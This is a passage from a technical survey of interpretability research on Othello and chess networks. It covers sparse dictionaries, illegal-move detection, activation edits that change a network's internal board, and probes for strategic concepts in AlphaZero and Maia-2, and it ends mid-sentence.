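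Another option is to change the network instead of adding a dictionary. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained chess networks and calculated coverage and reconstruction directly for the neurons in the sixth layer's MLP. In a mixture-of-experts network, several smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In their version, MoE-X, each expert uses ReLU so that many of its neurons output exactly zero, and the router prioritises the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons.

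| Network | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU, an earlier design meant to make neurons clearer | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both | 0.428 | 0.840 |

These networks predict chess moves about equally well. Most of the gain in reconstruction over a standard mixture of experts comes from ReLU, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Coverage hardly changed, so ReLU seems to have made more neurons precise without making individual neurons match individual squares better.

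The comparison between MoE-X and the ordinary network is not entirely even. Yang and colleagues matched the number of weights each network uses per token, but MoE-X has 16,384 neurons (eight experts with 2,048 each) and the ordinary network has 4,096. Coverage is based on the best unit for each property, so having four times as many candidates gives MoE-X an advantage even if its neurons are no clearer on average. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained ordinary network.

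The neurons of the ordinary trained network would be a more demanding baseline for SAEs than an SAE on an untrained network. Without any dictionary, these neurons reach a coverage of 0.356 and a reconstruction of 0.608, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for the SAE on an untrained network. Yang and colleagues also found that an ordinary network with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents on a narrower network. The wider network has a similar number of weights to the narrower network and its SAE combined. This shows that a dictionary isn't always necessary to get units that match the board this well, but it doesn't show that neurons are better units than latents, because the networks differ.

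### Detecting illegal moves

Coverage and reconstruction only measure how well a dictionary describes the board. Cao and colleagues tested whether dictionaries can also help detect illegal moves in Othello games. Othello-GPT occasionally makes illegal moves itself, and when they had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 885 were legal throughout.

They compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 latents, at the sixth layer, which they call layer 5 because they count from zero. Karvonen and colleagues had trained their SAEs at the same layer, and five of the eight dictionaries are ones they released. The other three are a BatchTopK SAE, SpaDE, and a new variant of SpaDE that measures similarity by angle instead of distance.

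With each design's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so any comparison would mainly have reflected sparsity. Cao and colleagues therefore aimed for an L0 of about 219 and chose the nearest available SAE of each type, which gave values between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, a twofold difference between dictionaries of the same size and similar sparsity. L0 alone is therefore a poor guide to what a dictionary contains, although part of the range may come from differences in how the two groups trained their SAEs.

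The detector itself needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation $z_t$ moves from one turn to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compares this with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same move number in legal games:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A positive $g_t$ means the step was shorter than usual. The final score $S_t$ is the average of $g$ over the current move and the next three, minus its average over the previous four, all multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. It is high when the steps suddenly become shorter, which tends to happen at an illegal move. Because the score depends on the next three moves, it can detect a violation only after they have been played.

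The test used two altered copies of each of 500 games. One copy replaced a move between moves 10 and 34 with an illegal one, and the other replaced the same move with a different legal one. All other moves stayed the same. In both copies, the later moves no longer fit the changed board, so this mismatch alone cannot explain why the illegal copy scores higher.

On the activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.681. Using the strengths of the latents instead, so that $d_t$ measures how much the dictionary's description changes, raised this to about 0.75 for the Gated SAE. Several other designs also did better than the activations, but not all. The gain looks slightly larger than it would on new games, because the best of eight was chosen on the same games used for the comparison. In a control test where the detector had to distinguish one legal replacement from another, its AUROC was close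 to 0.5 in every case, as expected.

They also tried two other measurements, the length of the activation vector and the angle between consecutive steps. Across the nine representations (the activations and the eight dictionaries), the distance between activations worked best for eight, and the angle never scored above 0.569.

A linear probe trained with labels to separate legal from illegal moves did considerably better than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.75 and an accuracy of 89% on held-out games. The comparison is only approximate because the two were tested on different sets of games, and the probe's set included moves from almost the whole game. The probe also had 27,743 training examples of each kind and could give each of the 512 dimensions its own weight, while the detector reduces the whole change to a single distance and discards its direction. A classifier trained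 on the latents would be a fairer test of whether the dictionary or the lack of labels limits the detector.

A second probe distinguished legal moves from each of the three kinds of illegal move with 78% accuracy. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest kind, with an F1 score of 0.64, and the unsupervised detector also did poorly on them (0.60 on the activations, compared with 0.76 for moves that flank nothing). This is unexpected, because they are the only kind that can be detected without tracking flips. One possible reason is that the probe uses the same direction for all 60 squares. Detecting a move onto an occupied square requires combining which square the player chose with whether that square was occupied, and a linear probe can't do that unless the network has already combined them.

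The board probe was much more dependable. Cao and colleagues found 1,000 positions where one legal move flipped exactly one disc and another left that disc alone. They compared how strongly the probe favoured "mine" over "yours" on that square after each move. The difference averaged 13.98 on the probe's logarithmic scale, which is a more than millionfold change in the odds. The two move lists differ only in the last move, so the probe responds to the flip itself and not just to the square's typical state at that point in the game.

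Someone has to define the violations and construct examples of them to train the supervised probes, whereas the detector needs only legal games. The detector could therefore in principle flag a kind of error that nobody had listed, but it could not identify which rule was broken. It would also raise many false alarms, since even the best version ranks a legal move and an illegal one in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

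## Changing the board inside the network

A network's moves may not follow a board that a probe can read, as Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello model showed. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model trained by reinforcement learning and tested on board positions. A direction in the model's middle layers tracked the turn, but pushing the activations along it didn't change the chosen move, while random pushes of the same size disrupted the output. Copying in the activation from a second board had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. When the activation was copied in at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the second board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying.

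### One square and a new set of legal moves

In board games, researchers can predict precisely what an edit should do. They change the part of an activation that encodes one square and leave the list of moves unchanged. A program works out which moves would be legal if that square had changed on the board. If the network's predictions switch to those moves, its output depends on what the edit changed.

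Take the position after C4 and C3, with Black to move, and change D4 from white to black:

```
     actual board     edited board
    B C D E F        B C D E F
2   . . . . .        . . . . .
3   . W . . .        . W . . .
4   . B W B .        . B B B .
5   . . B W .        . . B W .
6   . . . . .        . . . . .
```

On the actual board, Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. On the edited board, D3 is illegal because it no longer encloses any White discs, but B2 and F6 become legal. No real game can reach the edited board, since White's C3 was legal only because it flipped D4, so a network that predicts B2 and F6 can't have memorised those moves from games with this position.

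Li and colleagues score an edit by counting errors. If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, they list the network's $N$ most probable moves, then count the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Here $N$ is 5. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank C2, D3, E6 and F5 highest, with some illegal move in fifth place. It would usually make four errors, because D3 and the fifth move are illegal and B2 and F6 are missing.

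Some edits don't change the legal moves, so a network whose output didn't change would get a perfect score on them. Lee and colleagues exclude these edits and also require the edited board to be legal.

### Two ways to edit Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues edited the board through their non-linear probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activation until the probe's answer matched the board they wanted, $B'$:

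$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made this edit only at the latest move, starting after layer 4. The next layer ran on the edited activation, and they edited its output in the same way, repeating this through the last layer.

They edited several layers because later layers can still get information about the old board from the unedited activations at earlier moves. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, and the probe after layer 6 showed the old colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the old colour stopped coming back.

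Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition per layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_d,$$

where $w_d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Adding the "mine" direction turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc. Either edit changes the probe's reading by construction, so only the predicted moves can show whether the network uses the direction.

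| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, flip a disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, flip a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Added direction, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added direction, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Added direction, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracted "just flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The list of predicted moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so every illegal move predicted means a legal move was missed, and any prediction with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edited predictions had no errors, and an average of 0.02 means that at least 99% had none. The edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach.

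After about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network might be using a simpler method, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Yet editing the board inside the network still changed its predictions almost as reliably as it did earlier in the game. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers produce a rough estimate and later layers use the board to refine it.

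The last row tests the direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc should make the network predict moves as if that disc had not flipped. This removed about 71% of the errors, so the network appears to use the direction. The edit works less well than changing the square's owner directly.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that later layers may undo the edit. Editing a single layer could therefore fail even if the network uses the direction.

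A successful edit along a direction doesn't show that the network uses exactly that direction. In the mixed networks of Chawla and colleagues, Othello directions could edit DelFlank boards even though their average cosine similarity with DelFlank's own directions was only about 0.67.

Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were almost always those that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned some strategy.

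### Erasing a chess piece

Karvonen used edits to check the board probes for Chess-GPT. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) is the most detailed study of chess edits and the one that compares probes with SAEs.

The network is a 12-layer transformer trained on human games from Lichess, and each activation has 768 numbers. Most tokens are squares, so a knight's move from g1 to f3 is two tokens, "g1" and "f3", and the network first predicts which piece will move and then where it will go. Its top prediction is legal 99.9% of the time. Linear probes were trained at every layer for the contents of every square, with separate sets of probes for White's and Black's starting and ending squares.

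To erase a piece, they subtract the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If $w$ is the direction, the edit is

$$x' = x - \eta\, \lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

LayerNorm rescales an activation before it enters a layer. Dividing by $\lVert w \rVert$ gives the direction a length of one, and the other factor scales it to the size of the rescaled activation. The researchers then only had to choose $\eta$, which they set to 0.5.

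In an earlier study of the same kind of network, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) tried scaling the edit by factors from 0 to 2 on 500 games. The best factor fell quickly over the first few moves and then settled near 0.3, and factors outside a narrow range worked much worse. They suggest that later in a game the activation contains finer detail and that a large edit overwrites it.

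In each test, the researchers first run the network normally to find the piece it is most likely to move. They then erase that piece from the network's internal board and measure the legal move probability mass, which is the total probability the network gives to tokens that belong to a legal move on the target board, the board without the erased piece.

Suppose the network gives the bishop on c1 a probability of 0.60, the knight on g1 0.25, the pawn on d2 0.14, and illegal choices 0.01. The legal mass, which is the total probability of legal choices, is 0.99 on the actual board. On a board without the bishop, the same predictions have a legal mass of only 0.39. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.08 for the bishop, 0.50 for the knight, 0.40 for the pawn, and 0.02 for other illegal choices, the legal mass on that board rises to 0.90.

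The average across all probe edits was 0.888. The paper's abstract reports this average as an "88% success rate", but it is not the share of edits that succeeded. Without an edit, the average on the target board was 0.410, because the network already gives some probability to other pieces, so the probe edits achieved about 81% of the possible improvement.

Adding random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. A third kind of edit added the activation from six tokens later in the same game. The legal mass fell to 0.550 on the actual board and was only 0.620 on the later one. This may be partly because six tokens are three turns, so the added activation comes from the other player's turn.

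The chess test is easier to pass than the Othello one. The network only has to stop choosing the erased piece, so an edit that lowered the output for "c1" could score well without changing the network's representation of the board. In Othello, the network also has to predict moves that were illegal before the edit.

One example is harder to explain this way. After the pawn moves e4 and d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers then changed the network's internal board by adding black pawns on d7 and e5 and removing those on d5 and e7, which turns the position into a different opening where the e4 pawn is blocked. The network now gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn. None of the four directions used to make these changes was for the white pawn on e4.

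### Results by layer and by piece

The preprint of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), also reports the effects of probe edits by layer and piece. Edits to the token embeddings or after layer 1 have very little effect. Edits start to work after layer 2, are most effective between layers 3 and 7, and then become less effective. The probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8, so accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work. At layer 3, the probe classifies about 90% of squares correctly and edits work well, while at layer 10 it classifies about 93% correctly and edits work less well.

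The researchers' explanation is that an early edit comes before the network has worked out the board, and a late one comes after it has used the board to choose a move. The pattern also makes it less likely that the edits act directly on the output, because edits that did so should work best in the last layers.

The layer results don't fit easily with the overall figures. If edits at the first layers do almost nothing, they should leave the top choice unchanged in far more than 0.05% of cases. The average of 0.888 may therefore give little or no weight to those layers, although the preprint presents both results as coming from the same data.

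The preprint breaks down its results by piece only for Black, using about 286,000 edits. Most pieces can be erased from most squares. The clear exception is the black queen on a1, and queens elsewhere on the first rank are also hard to erase. The researchers suspect a connection with pawn promotion, which happens on that rank and which the network predicts badly because it is rare. But the tests stop at the 35th token, before either side has played ten moves, when few pawns have had time to promote. A queen on a1 may be too unusual that early for the probe to have learned a good direction.

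### The same position by different move orders

An edit uses one fixed direction for "white bishop on c1", which the probe learned from many games. The direction will work in a new game only if the network represents the bishop in much the same way whatever moves came before. This property is called path independence, and the Othello network trained on championship games seems to lack it.

Davis and colleagues took 200,000 move sequences and grouped those that end in the same position. They kept the groups with at least ten sequences, then compared the cosine similarity of activations within a group with that of activations in general.

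| Layer | Extra cosine within a group | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.6 |

Activations for the same position are much more alike than activations for different positions. The difference is statistically significant at every layer and grows in later layers. Davis and colleagues conclude that the network is path independent and that the same edit can therefore work at different times in a game.

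The result supports a weaker conclusion, because random pairs of positions are an easy comparison. They usually differ in the number of moves played and in the placement of many pieces, whereas two routes to the same position often share most of their moves. A stricter test would check whether two routes to the same board give more similar activations than two boards that differ by one piece. If they did, the network would be separating the position from its history quite precisely. An exact match isn't desirable, because the same arrangement of pieces can come with different castling rights. The success of the probe edits is probably better evidence that the directions carry over between games.

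### Edits made from SAE latents

Davis and colleagues also trained a Gated SAE with 12,288 latents for each layer, on a billion tokens. They used the latents to make two new directions for each piece and square.

- For the first, they trained a linear probe on the strengths of the latents instead of the activation. The probe has one weight per latent for each class, and the decoder turns those weights into a direction with 768 numbers.
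- For the second, they averaged the latents over positions with the piece on the square and over positions without it, then took the difference between the averages.

They subtracted these directions in the same way as the ordinary probe's. The abstract gives the SAE edits a success rate of 41%, but the score with no edit is also 41.0%. Both SAE edits did slightly better than that, but they had practically no effect, and the difference was statistically significant only because the sample was so large (403,848 results). If the three groups were about equal in size and spread, the reported p-values imply gains of roughly 0.4 percentage points for the difference of averages and 0.7 for the probe on latents.

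Davis and colleagues argue that an SAE learns whatever parts reduce its loss, and that these parts don't correspond to pieces, colours and squares. They don't think that information lost by the SAEs is the main reason, but their results support that explanation more than their argument suggests. The table shows how accurately each kind of probe reads the board.

| Layer | Probe on activations | Probe on latents |
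|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 93% | 78% |
| 7 | 95% | 81% |
| 10 | 93% | 88% |
| 12 | 93–94% | 87% |

A probe on the token embeddings alone, before the first layer, is 78% accurate. So almost everything the probe on latents found at layers 3 to 5, where ordinary edits work well, could be inferred from the latest token and its place in the move sequence.

Latents that divide the board strangely shouldn't cause this by themselves, because a probe on all of them can add the pieces of information back together. The decoder is linear, so if the ordinary probe $W$ reads the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, its scores are

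$$W\hat{x} = (W W_d)\, f(x) + W b_d,$$

which is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. A well-trained probe on the latents should therefore be at least as accurate as the ordinary probe is on the reconstruction. Since it scored only 78% at layer 5, either the reconstruction had lost much of the board or the probe on latents had not trained well.

The SAEs' other scores are consistent with a loss of information. Their reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the activations, which leaves a perpendicular part about a quarter as long as the activation. Replacing the activations with these reconstructions raised the network's prediction loss by 0.25 on average. Only about 14 latents were active at a time, while an opening position has up to 32 pieces. The SAE's constant vector could represent pieces on their starting squares, but 14 latents may still be too few for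 the rest. The edits never replaced an activation with its reconstruction, so reconstruction error could have affected them only by making the directions worse.

The second SAE edit has another problem. Because the decoder is linear, decoding a difference of average latents gives

$$W_d\big(\bar{f}_{\text{with}} - \bar{f}_{\text{without}}\big) = \bar{x}'_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}'_{\text{without}},$$

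where $\bar{x}'$ is the average reconstruction. The individual latents drop out. With a perfect SAE, this would be the difference between average activations, which anyone can calculate without a dictionary. Positions with and without a piece on some square also differ in other ways, such as how long the game has lasted, and the difference includes all of them. Davis and colleagues didn't report an edit using average activations, so the failure may come from averaging and not from the SAE.

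The scale $\eta$ may also have put both SAE edits at a disadvantage. Davis and Sukthankar had found that probe edits are very sensitive to $\eta$, and the best value for a probe direction may not be the best for the SAE directions. A direction less well aligned with the one that works may need a larger edit.

The ordinary probe is the better choice for erasing a known piece, because it takes less compute to train and its edits work, while these SAE edits don't. But both SAE methods start with labels for the piece and square, then combine all the latents those labels pick out. The experiment therefore tests whether latents can be combined into good directions for known concepts, but not whether any single latent affects the network's moves.

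To test a single latent $i$, one would switch it off where it is active:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Subtracting one latent's contribution from the activation leaves the rest unchanged, including anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The predicted effect of this change should be based on the latent's description. If a latent is active when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, switching it off should affect moves that depend on both pieces, and it might well leave the pawn and the knight free to move.

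## Strategic concepts in strong chess networks

AlphaZero, Leela and Maia-2 receive the board as input, so researchers want to know which strategic ideas these networks form from it, and whether people already have names for them. Any factorisation or dictionary produces dozens or thousands of unnamed directions. To show that one of them is a concept, researchers can again use predictions on new positions or edits to the activations, but the most demanding test is whether a person can learn it from examples and then find moves they would otherwise have missed.

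### Reading Stockfish's evaluation in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues started with named concepts. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of AlphaZero, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during its million training steps. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts the probes found can't have come from copying people.

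An AlphaZero activation has 16,384 numbers, enough for an ordinary linear probe to fit accidents in the training positions. The researchers therefore used sparse regression, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\,\big(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\big),$$

where $z_n$ is the activation for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept there. The penalty drives most of the probe's weights to zero, much as an SAE's penalty turns off most latents. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe first converts $w \cdot z_n + b$ into a probability.

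The score for a graded concept is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction for a held-out position and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative cases and rescaled the accuracy to the same range, so 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

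The same probes, trained on the raw input, served as a control. They predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input, so the network had partly computed those concepts. A second control replaced the concept values with random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary labels.

Linear probes predicted Stockfish 8's total evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. At 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the evaluation. The $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

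Concepts also differed in where they appeared:

- Checks and possible captures of the queen became easier to read over the first few layers.
- Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to read all the way through the network. AlphaZero normally relies on a separate search to look ahead, so this suggests that the network does at least one move of looking ahead by itself.
- Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

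Probes predicted some concepts poorly at every layer. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop scored low even at its best layer, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a pawn concept may need more weights. They also describe how a sparse probe could miss part of a concept that the network represents fully. For example, if one set of 64 numbers in the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured, the probe may keep weights only for the squares where players most often capture queens.

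A probe's errors can also show how its label differs from what the network computes. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe after layer 10 was furthest from Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture, because its search plays out exchanges before it evaluates a position. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position before the exchanges are played out, so it makes sense for it to represent the coming capture. Twelve positions is a small sample, but this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried.

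They then used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the fitted weights took about 128,000 training steps to approach the piece values taught to beginners. When the inputs were a set of Stockfish concepts, material helped predict the estimate from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. These results show that the concepts correlate with AlphaZero's estimate, but not that AlphaZero uses them, because a player with a safer king often has other advantages as well.

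Testing a concept's causal effect by changing the board position would be difficult, because concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. Moving the queen out of danger would remove the concept "the queen can be captured" but add "the king is in check". Editing the activations avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

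### The same concepts at every rating

Maia-2 can imitate players of different ratings in the same position. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions where it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They wanted to know whether Maia-2 represents chess concepts less well when it imitates a weak player.

Probes for 172 concepts in Maia-2 averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 rating levels was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one level also worked at the others. The researchers conclude that a lack of these concepts doesn't explain why Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings.

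That seems right, but Maia-2's design makes part of the result unsurprising. The ratings enter only in the transformer blocks, after a convolutional encoder has processed the board, so any concepts the encoder has computed stay in the residual stream unless the blocks remove them. Probes on the encoder's output would show how much of the 96% was there before the rating could have any effect.

### Familiar positions and unfamiliar openings

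Many features of a position occur together in ordinary games, so a probe for a strategic concept could rely on features that merely accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues found a first-layer unit that receives information only from the squares around e4, but whose activation also correlated with rooks on a1 and a8. The unit responds to a pattern on d3, e3 and f3 that occurs almost entirely in certain openings, when the rooks usually haven't moved yet.

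Chess960 is a useful check on probes because it shuffles the back-rank pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements. Familiar openings no longer help, but the rules of movement and ideas such as control of the centre stay the same. If a probe trained on ordinary chess becomes less accurate on Chess960 positions, it may have learned to recognise openings instead of the concept.

If a probe trained on ordinary games is less accurate on Chess960 positions, that alone doesn't show that the network has memorised openings and lacks the concept. The network may represent the concept less clearly in positions unlike those it trained on, or the concept may be harder to judge there. Training a new probe on Chess960 positions would help to distinguish these explanations. If the new probe does well, the network has the information and the old probe's weights were suited to ordinary games. If it does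 badly, the problem is more likely to lie in the network, unless a probe on the raw board loses as much accuracy.

### Factors without labels

To avoid missing or favouring concepts because of their own list, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels.

AlphaZero's activation at one layer consists of 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, none of them negative. The researchers stacked the activations for 10,000 positions into a matrix $Z$ with one row per square, 640,000 rows in all, and looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

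$$\min_{\Omega,\,F}\ \lVert Z - \Omega F \rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \Omega \ge 0,\ F \ge 0.$$

Each row of $F$ is a factor, a pattern of 256 numbers. Each row of $\Omega$ lists how much of each factor a square contains. For example, if the factors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a square with the activation (2, 3, 5) contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. Because no number can be negative, factors cannot cancel each other, which tends to make each one look like a recognisable part.

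The factors resemble an SAE's dictionary, but there are only 36 per layer for 256 dimensions, far fewer than an SAE usually learns. If AlphaZero represents hundreds of concepts at one layer, 36 factors must combine or omit many of them.

To interpret a factor, the researchers displayed its 64 weights as shading on the board. In the first layer, one factor marked diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares towards the upper right. The network can represent longer moves only in later layers because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. This fits the probe results, in which threats became easier to read layer by layer. In layer 3, another factor counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. A further factor seemed to mark good moves for the player whose turn it was, and it strongly shaded an undefended enemy queen.

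McGrath and colleagues left most factors unexplained in the later layers, where unfamiliar strategic ideas seem most likely. They may have used the wrong number of factors, or the activations stored for a square may no longer describe that square. Their interpretations of the named factors rest on visual inspection of about 50 positions, and they say an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. None of the factors they describe represents an idea new to chess players.

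### Concepts from the lines AlphaZero rejected

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and strong human players don't. They used its search, which explores possible continuations from a position and chooses one. If a concept explains the choice, positions along the chosen line should score higher on some direction in activation space than positions along a rejected line.

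They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Whatever explains the disagreement is probably something that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each concept they then looked for the sparsest vector that satisfies

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad\text{for every depth } t \le T,$$

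where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at depth $t$ of the chosen and rejected lines. Suppose the chosen line gives (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The direction (1, 0) satisfies both constraints, but (0, 1) fails the second. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The researchers added further rejected lines that branch off later, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies everything, so the calculation presumably also requires a minimum margin.)

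This method is unsupervised concept discovery, since nobody labels the positions. It differs from dictionary learning because it calculates each vector separately, and the vectors don't have to add up to the activations. The search also provides a kind of label by marking one line of play as better than another.

Schut and colleagues first tried the approach on concepts with human labels. Vectors found at layer 19 satisfied the inequality in 99% of held-out cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the vector for a puzzle theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, and vectors with better held-out scores produced larger gains. The researchers tested the new concepts differently, in two stages.

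**Teachability.** For each vector, the researchers collected example positions where the chosen line scores higher than the rejected one at every depth. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some examples, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

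In the reported cases, students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also did better when tested on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from the examples being good training material in general, rather than from the particular concept.

To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They calculated a series of perpendicular directions to describe each set of activations. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original vectors would survive both stages.

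At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, although the inputs spanned nearly the same number (728 and 730). This gave some reason to expect a difference between the two sets. But both sets come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows which directions the network uses in positions that people reach. It doesn't show which ideas people have, and a well-known idea could pass the filter if it matters more often in AlphaZero's games.

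### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players, each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

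| Grandmaster | Puzzles before and after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 each | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 each | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 each | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 each | 38% | 44% |

Across all players, the percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they studied the lines and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one puzzle.

One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, but the way AlphaZero combines it with the sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's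 four moves for this concept before studying its lines, and two of four on the new puzzles afterward.

The opposite happened with another concept, which involved valuing space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the start, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because of a reply that would keep Black's extra material.

A person learning to use a concept is better evidence than a plausible description of a few positions, but this study lacks the comparison needed to make it convincing. Schut and colleagues taught some networks with random positions for comparison, but they had no grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines for random positions. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is wrong, a strong player might start looking for quieter or stranger moves in general. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty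 varied. The grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, and the results suggest but don't establish that the particular concepts were the reason.

### Contrasting lines inside a dictionary

The contrast between better and worse lines can also shape a dictionary. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained SAEs on a convolutional version of Leela. Each input joins two activations, one from the starting position and one from a later position on either an optimal or a suboptimal line. The latents form two groups: $c$, for what the lines have in common, and $d$, for what sets them apart. An additional loss term encourages this division:

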